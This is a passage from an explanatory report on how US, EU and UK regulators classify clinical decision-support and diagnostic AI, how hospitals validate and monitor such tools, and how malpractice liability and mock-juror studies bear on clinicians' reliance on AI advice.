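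Measurements from monitoring equipment are harder to classify. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. Hourly heart rate and oxygen readings also form a pattern, while vital signs taken at separate appointments generally don't.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria, and on 29 January it reissued the new version with a small correction. The law did not change, and guidance is not binding, but developers use it to judge whether they need the agency's permission to sell a product.

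| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single specific recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails criterion 3, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score for a specific disease | Fails criterion 3 | The FDA removed this statement and lists some scores for which it does not intend to enforce device rules |
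| Time-critical decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | No longer a general test under criterion 3, but still fail criterion 4 |
| Automation bias | A reason to treat single outputs as devices | A consideration in deciding whether clinicians can review the basis |

The FDA calls its new approach to software that gives a single recommendation "enforcement discretion", which means the software is still legally a device but the agency chooses not to apply the rules. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that this lets the FDA change its mind later.

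In its guidance, the FDA says it does not intend to regulate, for example, a score that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same score would need review if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours, because a clinician would have too little time to check it. The FDA also does not intend to regulate a score for the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. A prediction stops being time-critical somewhere between 24 hours and 90 days, but the guidance gives no cutoff.

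In 2022, the FDA argued that clinicians are more likely to accept a single answer than one item from a list, and cited a 2004 paper on automation bias in time-critical decision support. The 2026 guidance still defines automation bias and says that urgency makes it worse, but drops the claim about single answers.

The FDA made these changes without asking for public comment first. It had published drafts in 2017 and 2019 before issuing the 2022 guidance, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). The revision history of the 2026 guidance refers to a procedure that FDA rules reserve for existing practices and minor policy changes. Gonzalez and Newberger consider the changes more than minor and the lack of consultation unusual.

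### Arguments for and against the change

Martin Makary, then FDA commissioner, said the agency needed to "adapt with the times", according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026). He presented the changes as a way to promote innovation and investment in AI.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics also objected to the 2022 guidance on legal grounds, accusing the FDA of adding conditions that Congress had not written. One critic, Senator Bill Cassidy, objected in April 2024 that the guidance departed from the Cures Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. The critics have a point, since the third criterion mentions neither risk scores nor urgency.

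The evidence for the FDA's earlier preference for lists was also weak. Radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed more of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when it gave a ranked list than when it gave a short answer. That comparison was too uncertain to prove that lists are worse, but it gives regulators little reason to assume they are safer. A rule that favours lists could also lead developers to add implausible diagnoses to avoid review.

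The main argument against the change is that more software can now reach clinicians without anyone outside the company checking whether it works. Gonzalez and Newberger accept that the FDA was sometimes too cautious about low-risk software, but warn that risk scores can endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly. A score can be much less accurate in a hospital than its maker reports, as Epic's sepsis model was. A poor long-range score may be even harder to spot, because years can pass before anyone knows whether its predictions were right.

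The new policy also leaves developers to judge whether "only one option is clinically appropriate", which physicians may disagree about. The phrase is especially hard to apply to a risk score, because a 12% chance of a heart attack isn't a treatment option.

Lawyers disagree about how big the change is. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, while Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) describes the FDA's actions that week as a significant shift. As one of those actions, on 7 January the FDA withdrew separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices. The decision support guidance it reissued three weeks later still refers developers to the withdrawn document.

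### Classifying three products

| Criterion | Mammography flagging tool | Sepsis risk score with alerts | LLM that ranks diagnoses from a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No image or signal | Fails | Passes with laboratory results and occasional vital signs; fails with hourly monitoring | Passes with text; fails if it analyses a scan |
| 2. Medical information | Fails | Passes if it passes criterion 1 | Passes for the record; unclear for its other sources |
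| 3. Recommendations | Fails | Fails | Passes with a ranked list |
| 4. Reviewable basis | Makes no difference | Fails | Disputed |
| Result | Device | Device | Unsettled |

Enforcement discretion clearly does not cover the mammography tool, because that discretion applies only to software that meets all the other criteria, and the tool does not.

A sepsis alert gives a specific diagnostic output and calls for quick action. The FDA lists such an alarm as a device that fails criteria 3 and 4. Showing the score in the patient's record without an alarm would probably not change that classification, because sepsis can become life-threatening within hours and the FDA also intends to regulate a cardiovascular score that covers only the next 24 hours.

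Despite this classification, hospitals used sepsis scores that the FDA had never reviewed. In April 2024, the agency authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, which its maker, Prenosis, describes as the first AI diagnostic tool for sepsis to be authorised. Epic's model had been in wide use for years by then. Hospitals also build their own scores. Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that these systems should be regulated, but not as commercial devices.

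The LLM is the hardest to classify. It can meet the first criterion if it reads only notes, laboratory values and radiologists' reports. But many current models also accept images, and a product that lets a physician upload a scan for analysis would be a device.

An LLM's training data could keep it from meeting the second criterion. Faruq and Deoras give the example of software that drafts a diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's findings. The software fails that criterion if nobody can verify that its information comes from well-understood and accepted sources. An LLM trained on text from across the web would have trouble meeting it, while one that relies on a curated set of guidelines might come closer.

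A ranked list of diagnoses meets the third criterion. The FDA would also tolerate a single diagnosis if the alternatives are very unlikely and the software meets the other criteria.

The fourth criterion is the most contested. The FDA recommends that the maker explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how the maker developed and tested it, and what was missing from the patient's data. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that LLMs can't meet the criterion because they lack the transparency that the exemption assumes. An LLM's answer comes from a calculation that no clinician can inspect, and any reasons it writes are simply more output. Its citations may be invented, or may be real papers that don't support the claim.

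A developer could answer that the FDA doesn't ask clinicians to follow every calculation. The guidance lists "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a maker can summarise, at a level of detail suited to the user. That suggests a general description may be enough, though "AI/ML techniques" also includes simple models that a clinician could follow. None of the FDA's examples mentions an LLM, so it remains unclear whether a general description of one would be enough. An LLM sold for emergencies would fail the fourth criterion anyway.

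Device law depends on what the maker intends a product to do, but a physician can paste a case into a general chatbot whose maker never offered it for diagnosis.

### The FDA's plans for generative AI

In September 2026, no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive. This means US physicians send millions of clinical questions each month to LLMs that the FDA has not reviewed as devices.

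In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it might review such products. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposal to rate each function's risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA would then assess the software in two stages, somewhat as medical boards assess doctors. The first would be benchmark tests of knowledge, communication and safety, and the second would confirm that the software works under realistic conditions.

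That second stage could range from a check on old patient data to a randomised trial. Researchers would learn little about over-reliance from the cheaper options. In shadow deployment, for example, the software runs without affecting care, so researchers can count its mistakes but can't see whether clinicians would follow them. This matters because, in the vignette trials, physicians with GPT-4 often performed quite differently from GPT-4 alone.

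In a paper requesting public feedback, the FDA asks whether a tool is riskier when used by a generalist than by a specialist, and whether a chatbot may become more directive as a conversation goes on, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper sets no requirements. It has drawn more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

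Two products that draft chest X-ray reports may soon test the agency's approach. In 2026, the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. This status is meant to speed up development and review, but it does not allow a company to sell the product.

### What clearance of an imaging tool requires

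A mammography flagging tool is usually a Class II device, the middle of three US risk classes. Its maker normally applies for 510(k) clearance, which requires showing that the tool is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on the market. If no suitable device exists, the maker can use the De Novo process instead.

FDA regulations add requirements for each type of imaging software. Makers of software that both detects and helps diagnose lesions must show that readers perform better with the software than without it, usually through a reader study in which several radiologists read the same scans both ways. Makers of software that only moves urgent scans up the worklist can rely on tests of the software alone.

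These regulations don't require makers to plant wrong suggestions in a reader study. The FDA's guidance on studies of detection software doesn't recommend it either, and it allows enriched test sets. A reader study will normally include some of the software's own mistakes, but the maker can pass based on the overall result without showing how readers did on those scans.

A large loss on those scans could easily go unnoticed because a small gain on the many cancers that the software flags can outweigh it, as the earlier break-even calculation showed. The tool would still help on balance, but a hospital that saw only the overall result would not know how badly readers did when the software flagged nothing.

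Many products have reached the market with less evidence than a reader study. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Of these, 24% had no clinical performance study. Only 8% of the investigations were prospective and 2% were randomised trials. The article also reports that devices without clinical validation were 2.8 times more likely to be recalled, although they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

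### US transparency rules for health records

A separate federal rule covers decision support built into electronic health records, whether or not it counts as a medical device. The health department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, which certifies record software, finalised the rule around the start of 2024. Since January 2025, makers of certified record software have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply, including its purpose, the data behind it, uses to avoid and how well it performed in tests.

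The rule would have helped a hospital considering Epic's first sepsis model ask the right questions. But it sets no minimum accuracy, and a maker can state that no outside validation is available. It also doesn't apply to an LLM that a physician opens in a separate browser window.

In December 2025, the same office proposed removing these disclosures as part of HTI-5, a wider deregulation plan. A proposal has no effect until the office issues a final rule, so a hospital that relies on the disclosures should check whether they still apply.

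### Classification in the European Union

Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It moves to Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Before software in any of these classes can go on sale, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product or its maker. The MDR has no exemption for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations.

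EU and US law differ most clearly on simple tools. The FDA's list of non-device software includes alerts about drug interactions and allergies. But according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in a case about French prescribing software that a program can be a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect such problems.

Under Rule 11, the mammography tool, the sepsis score and the diagnostic LLM would all be in Class IIa or higher if their makers sell them for these purposes, but the exact class is harder to predict. A literal reading would put all three in Class III, because a missed cancer, a missed case of sepsis and a wrong diagnosis can all be fatal, but EU guidance also considers how much weight the software's information has in the decision. Prof. Valmed, the LLM system from the rheumatology trial, is in Class IIb, according to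 *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*. As of January 2026, it was the only LLM system for individual decision support that counted as a medical device in the EU, according to *Blocking the Reflection*.

It seems reasonable to give more weight to information that "drives" a decision than to information that only "informs" one, but a maker's choice of word doesn't determine which the software does in practice. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the legal distinction depends on the maker's stated purpose, whereas the software's real influence depends on how clinicians behave. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, pathologists gave an AI estimate nearly as much weight as their own, and labelling it "informative" would not necessarily have changed that.

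In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the MDR that would loosen the rules for some software by moving it into a lower risk class, according to the medtech article in Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to approve the proposal.

### The AI Act's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if a notified body must assess it, so all three example products would probably qualify.

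Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Makers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, a possible tendency to rely too much on the output, especially when the system gives recommendations for human decisions.

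This is more explicit than US law, but "aware" is a low standard. The article sets no minimum share of errors that a clinician should catch and doesn't require makers to measure that share. A maker could try to comply with a warning in the manual and an hour of training. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had far more training than that, and planted errors still misled them.

Nor does the duty apply yet to medical devices. The EU postponed it in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports it approved in June. The package entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. There are now two dates:

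| Type of high-risk system | Date the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, including medical devices that need a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The later date of August 2028, a year after the original one, therefore applies to most diagnostic AI, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). But Annex III also lists systems that triage emergency patients, so their makers should not assume they have that long.

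The Omnibus could also narrow the duty before it starts. It limits some of the Act's requirements where the MDR already gives equal or better protection, and the Commission has to settle the details by 2 August 2027. The MDR requires makers to reduce the risk of user error, so the Commission may have to decide whether that general duty protects patients from over-reliance as effectively as Article 14 would. Machinery makers got a broader exemption from the Act, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026), which describes the provisional deal from May.

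### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) still applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU directives. Much diagnostic software falls into Class I, the lowest class, so its makers can certify it themselves. Since 2022, the MHRA has planned to move much of this software into higher classes that require an outside assessment. Many imaging products have already had an outside assessment because transitional rules also allow devices with an EU CE mark.

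The MHRA's guidance on stand-alone software makes a distinction similar to that in US law. Decision support may fall outside device law if it only provides information and the professional ultimately relies on her own knowledge. Software that interprets data she doesn't review herself may be a device.

Wider reform is under way. Since 2024, the MHRA has run AI Airlock, a scheme in which companies and regulators work through the problems of particular AI products. In September 2025, it set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to recommend a new framework in 2026. Stronger rules on monitoring devices after sale, in force since June 2025, could help reveal faulty software. But a radiologist who misses a cancer because the AI raised no alert may never realise there is an incident to report.

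### Does reviewing the basis catch errors?

US law relies most on clinicians' review, because software that supports this review can fall outside device regulation entirely. But the fourth criterion for this exclusion depends on what the maker intends the software to enable. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test usability, but it doesn't require evidence that clinicians who review the basis for a recommendation reject more wrong advice.

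The assumption is most plausible for simple rules. A clinician who gets an allergy alert can look up the allergy and decide whether it matters, and in the study by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians were usually right to override these alerts. But they overrode alerts about drugs and kidney disease just as often, and most of those overrides were inappropriate. Clinicians may therefore not check the basis for an alert even when they could do so in seconds.

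The evidence is worse for more complex advice. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial were misled even though they had reference sources and no emergency to deal with, which is most of what the FDA considers necessary for independent review. The trial did not test the background information that the FDA recommends, such as validation results, which might have helped. But the experiments on explanations give little reason for optimism, since showing clinicians what had influenced the AI mostly failed to protect them from wrong advice.

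This kind of review is also poorly suited to catching omissions. If an LLM lists five diagnoses but leaves out the correct one, a physician can check the reasons for all five and find nothing wrong. She would have to think of the missing disease herself, as she would without the software.

Regulators could test the assumption by asking makers to show clinicians a mix of right and wrong recommendations, with and without the basis for them, and measure how many of each clinicians accept. Reader studies of imaging tools already include scans that the software got wrong, so as a first step makers could report readers' accuracy on those scans separately, without any extra readings. Most studies would contain too few of these scans for a precise figure, but a loss of accuracy as large as the one in Taib and colleagues' experiment might still be visible.

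## Hospital oversight, professional standards and liability

A regulator decides whether a company may sell a flagging tool, but the hospital that buys the tool decides how radiologists use it. Many of the experiments on over-reliance tested factors that a hospital can change.

### What a hospital controls

A hospital can sometimes choose the threshold for a flag as well as the product. The manufacturer's default may not suit local scanners and patients, and Google's mammography system needed new thresholds when 12 NHS sites tried it. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (2026) recommends that hospitals keep using vendors' models but adjust the threshold when local tests show a need, and recalibrate a model only where the product supports this and the law permits it. A hospital that alters a device too much may take on the manufacturer's legal duties.

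The best threshold also depends on how many false alerts staff will tolerate. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists about a tool that detects bleeding in the brain. Only 18.5% agreed that false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable, and 33.8% said the time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits. A higher threshold would reduce false alerts but leave more bleeds unflagged.

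With some products, the hospital may also decide whether marks appear before or after the radiologist's own reading. It also sets the rules for disagreements. MASAI's radiologists were told to recall women with the highest scores unless the AI was obviously wrong. In the US practices that used DeepHealth's software, a specialist could question a colleague's decision but not change it.

The hospital also decides what to record. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions permanently keep the AI's findings on their archived images. This does not record what the radiologist thought before she saw those findings.

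### What current guidance recommends

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, incident reporting, bias and training. Radiology organisations have added more specific advice.

**Local validation.** The Joint Commission and CHAI tell hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they will validate it on a sample that represents local patients. *ESR Essentials* (2025), from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, recommends local testing even for products with a CE mark, using images that were not used to develop the tool. RAD Magazine's *From procurement to post-market surveillance* suggests that hospitals can also start with shadow deployment, in which the tool runs but does not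 yet influence care.

More than 20 of the 70 hospitals in the Netherlands have software that detects fractures, and each tests it locally first, according to European Medical Journal's *Ethical AI in Radiology*. A speaker quoted there doubts that this is sustainable, since no hospital retests an approved drug on its own patients. She attributes the difference partly to AI's unusual sensitivity to changes in scanners, image processing and patients. Sharing tests among hospitals with similar equipment would reduce duplication, though each hospital would still have to check its own installation.

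The Joint Commission and CHAI want hospitals to designate a person with suitable technical expertise to lead the use of AI, and to ensure that their boards receive regular reports. In the UK, a 2025 draft from the Royal College of Radiologists recommended naming one person to oversee monitoring and report to the clinical director.

The Royal College of Radiologists' 2024 guidance on deploying AI left out monitoring after sale, which it treated as the industry's responsibility. The college's 2026 guidance sets standards for departments to do their own monitoring. Joint Commission and CHAI recommend more frequent checks on tools that inform clinical decisions, and an extra check when an update might have changed performance. The American College of Radiology (2026) has approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, which covers governance, acceptance testing and monitoring. It also runs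 a registry, Assess-AI, that helps practices track how their tools perform.

**Incident reporting.** Under the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance, hospitals should handle an unsafe recommendation or a sharp loss of performance after an update like any other patient safety event. They should share the details, without names, with an independent organisation that can look for patterns across hospitals. However, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that hospitals report too few problems with medical devices for anyone to rely on such reports.

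**Withdrawal.** The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance does not specify when a hospital should switch off a tool. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* (2026) recommends setting "stop rules" and making someone responsible for applying them. A rule might suspend the software if it flags an unusual number of scans for two months in a row, or if an update arrives without test results.

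A service also needs enough radiologists to continue without the AI. Double reading for 20,000 women a year takes 40,000 readings. If AI had cut that number by 44%, as in MASAI, switching it off would require about 340 extra readings a week. A service that had reduced its staff to match might keep using a tool it no longer trusted.

### Which parts are binding

Most of this guidance is voluntary. Fenwick's *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* calls the US recommendations non-binding, and the planned Joint Commission certification will be voluntary. Imaging facilities that follow the American College of Radiology's parameter can earn a designation, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, SIIM approve AI practice parameter, launch Assess-AI registry*.

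Some duties come from law. US hospitals must follow HIPAA's federal privacy and security rules when an AI tool uses identifiable patient data. US mammography facilities must review their outcomes every year and follow up positive mammograms, whether or not they use AI. In England, the NHS treats two clinical safety standards as mandatory, DCB0129 for makers of health software and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy it. The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems.

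Voluntary guidance can still matter in court. ACR and SIIM's *Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence* says that the college's standards do not themselves establish the legal standard of care. But it cites a 2003 Arizona appeal decision, *Stanley v. McCarver*, in which a concurring opinion called specialty organisations' published standards useful for determining what a doctor owed a patient. A hospital that ignored the monitoring advice could therefore have to explain why, even though no law required it to comply.

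### How many hospitals test their tools

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey of US hospitals. In 2024, 71% used predictive AI built into their electronic health records. Among those hospitals:

| Check | At least some models | All or most models | Answered "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
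| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after introduction | 79% | 58% | 18% |

About half of the invited hospitals responded to the survey, usually through their chief information officer, who may not know exactly what each department does. The survey didn't measure how good the checks were, so a single comparison with old records could count as an evaluation. It covers models in health records, including some for billing and scheduling, and provides little information about imaging AI.

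Healthcare Dive reports lower figures from a *Health Affairs* study of the 2023 survey, which found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias. Chang and colleagues found almost the same 2023 figures, 63% and 44%, for hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models, so the two analyses may differ mainly in what they counted. Hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger health systems were more likely to test locally. Patients at poorer, independent hospitals may therefore depend more on the vendor's own tests.

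In 74% of hospitals, more than one group was accountable for evaluating the models. Sharing this responsibility could bring in useful expertise, but it could also leave nobody with the authority to withdraw a tool. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) says that monitoring of radiology AI often relies on informal feedback, occasional audits and incident reports.

### What a year's audit can show

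Even a careful hospital may have too few cancers to detect a problem. Consider a service that screens 20,000 women a year, of whom 6 in every 1,000 have cancer. That makes 120 cancers. If radiologists using AI find 96 of them, their sensitivity is 80%. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{120}}\approx0.07$$

Here $p$ is the sensitivity and $n$ is the number of cancers. The true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 87%. If true sensitivity fell from 80% to 74% the next year, about seven more women would have a missed cancer, and a standard comparison of the two years would detect the fall only about one time in five.

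Radiologists' performance when the AI gives no flag is even harder to measure. If the AI misses 20% of the cancers, only 24 cases a year provide any evidence. The table assumes that radiologists find half of those 24.

| Cancers counted | Number | Found | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, one year | 120 | 80% | ±7 points |
| All, five years | 600 | 80% | ±3 points |
| Missed by the AI, one year | 24 | 50% | ±20 points |
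| Missed by the AI, five years | 120 | 50% | ±9 points |

Collecting data for five years would help, but the vendor will probably have replaced the software by then. Each year's figures also arrive late because interval cancers take time to appear. Pooling data from many hospitals is faster, and a registry such as Assess-AI could make this easier if hospitals recorded the same information.

A hospital can detect some technical problems much sooner by counting flags. At the 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity used earlier, the software would flag about 91 mammograms a month, and the count would usually vary between 73 and 109 by chance alone. A jump to 140 after a scanner upgrade would be obvious within weeks. But the hospital could not tell from a steady count whether radiologists were still searching the unflagged scans properly.

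Radiologists could also reread a random sample of scans that the AI called normal. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests this for software that reports X-rays without a radiologist. In breast screening, this would be a slow way to find missed cancers, because 1,000 unflagged mammograms would contain only one or two.

### Why the first opinion should be on record

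If a radiologist clears a mammogram that later turns out to show cancer, the hospital can't tell from the final report whether the AI influenced her. She may have overlooked the cancer, or noticed it and then changed her mind when the AI didn't flag it. To tell which happened, the hospital needs a record of her opinion from before she saw the AI's output, saved so that she can't edit it afterwards.

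Suppose a service has these records for the 24 cancers that its AI missed:

| Before seeing the AI's output | Recalled afterwards | Cleared afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Would recall | 9 | 5 |
| Would clear | 1 | 9 |

The first opinions show that radiologists dropped five correct recalls and gained one. Without them, the service would know only that radiologists recalled 10 of the 24 women, which might mean that the cancers were hard to see. The difference could still be chance (p = 0.22), but three such years would bring the totals to 15 and 3, which would be very unlikely by chance. Meanwhile, the service could review the five cases individually.

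To interpret them, the service would also need the software version, threshold, marks and scores that the radiologist saw. Even then, some radiologists may have changed their minds just because they looked again. They may also search less carefully the first time if they know that the AI's marks will follow, and the service couldn't tell that from the record.

Clinicians may dislike such records for their own reasons. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), one of ten physicians interviewed worried that recording whether they accepted or rejected the AI's advice could affect their legal liability.

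### Who answers for a mistake

In both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the physician owed her a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused her injury. A physician fails to meet that duty by not acting as a reasonably careful physician would have in the same situation. Following or rejecting the AI's advice does not by itself determine whether the physician was negligent, so a physician who follows wrong advice can still be liable for negligence.

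Other parties may share the liability. Hospitals are usually liable for their employees' negligence and may also be at fault themselves, for example if they keep using software they know to be faulty. A patient might also sue the maker over a defective product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring in new product liability rules that explicitly cover software and do not require a patient to prove that the maker was negligent.

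Radiologists disagree about who should be legally responsible for harm involving AI. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to bear the responsibility, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

*It's still 100% on me* (2026) describes a physician who had testified in a malpractice case that did not involve AI. The defendant had consulted a colleague but departed from professional guidelines, and was held liable after the patient was harmed. The physician who testified thought the law would treat an AI's opinion like the colleague's. Another physician saw hospital guidelines as protection against liability, which gives hospitals a reason to write down when clinicians may overrule a tool. A rule requiring radiologists to act on every flag would give less protection to one who had good reason to ignore a flag.

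Court decisions offer little guidance so far. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, say there are too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. Most malpractice cases settle out of court, and the rest can take years. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to judge invented cases.

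### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 participants. They read about two radiologists facing lawsuits, one who had missed bleeding in the brain and one who had missed an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. For the brain bleed, the results were:

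| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Radiologists therefore fared worst when they disagreed with a correct AI. Bernstein suggests that people assume AI is always right and become more sympathetic to radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes. Another possible explanation for the 33% is that the bleed seems hard to detect if even a system with a low error rate missed it.

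The same team then tested whether the order of reading matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The patient received a blood thinner and suffered permanent brain damage. Some participants learned that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and others that he had read it without the AI and then again with it.

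Participants sided with the patient in 106 of 142 cases (74.6%) when the radiologist read the scan once and in 74 of 140 (52.9%) when he read it twice. The difference of about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33) is unlikely to be due to chance. An independent first reading may make the radiologist seem more careful, even though he missed the bleed both times. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that practices would have to weigh the lower legal risk against the extra reading time.

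This supports recording a first opinion, but only in the situation tested. The jurors did not judge a radiologist who spotted the bleed and then dismissed it because the AI raised no alert. A record of that could count heavily against her. The jurors also read only a short summary, without hearing from expert witnesses or discussing the case with each other.

### How jurors and physicians judge treatment advice

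Tacconelli and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends to treatment and to Germany, where court-appointed experts strongly influence malpractice decisions. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who suffered harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the physician had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful physicians could have made the same decision.

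| AI's advice and physician's choice | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for one of the physicians' ratings, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

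All three groups rated a physician who rejected standard advice as less reasonable than one who accepted it. When the advice was nonstandard, they rated accepting and rejecting it similarly. Among US adults, the AI's advice affected the rating even when the treatment was the same. A physician who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 for reasonableness if the AI had recommended that dose and 5.03 if the AI had recommended something else.

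Some legal scholars had expected the law to discourage physicians from following unusual AI advice, because courts tend to favour standard care. These ratings give little support to that concern, although a court could reach a different verdict. The evidence from German physicians is less precise, and their preference for accepting nonstandard advice could be nearly as large as for standard advice. Tacconelli and colleagues also excluded almost half of the US adults they recruited, for not finishing the survey or for failing attention checks.

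### Does fear of liability make radiologists defer to AI?

A radiologist who expects jurors to punish her for rejecting a correct flag has a reason to act on flags she doubts. Suppose she normally recalls a woman for more tests if the chance of cancer is above 4%, which makes sense if a missed cancer is 24 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. If the legal risk of overruling a flag makes a miss seem 36 times as bad, her cutoff for flagged scans falls to about 2.7%. She would then recall a flagged woman whose chance of cancer she puts at 3%, whom she would otherwise have sent home.

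Grayson Baird, a co-author of the mock-juror studies, makes a similar argument in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. He says the consequences of wrongly disagreeing with AI discourage radiologists from disagreeing with it, and that patients bear the resulting anxiety, extra tests and expense. But the studies measured jurors' judgments, not what radiologists do.

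Fear of liability could also make clinicians more wary of AI. All ten physicians in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* worried that relying on it uncritically could amount to negligence. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which physicians may use AI too little when liability is moderate, but too much when liability is high, because developers then have more reason to make the AI accurate.

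The closest evidence of defensive behaviour comes from Kim and colleagues' aneurysm experiment, in which two of the nine readers said they would feel obliged to follow up a flagged finding for legal reasons. In the survey about the brain-bleed detector, only 2 of 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, but radiologists might still order another scan defensively because of a flag they don't trust.

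Radiologists in routine screening don't defer to every flag. They rejected more than half of the alerts in PRAIM and most of the strongest warnings in MASAI. But those studies took place in Germany and Sweden, where radiologists don't face American juries, and neither measured fear of lawsuits. Researchers could test whether fear of lawsuits changes US radiologists' decisions by giving them all the same false flags and telling a random half that a permanent record of each disagreement with the AI would be available in a lawsuit. If that half recalled more healthy women, fear of liability would be the likely reason.
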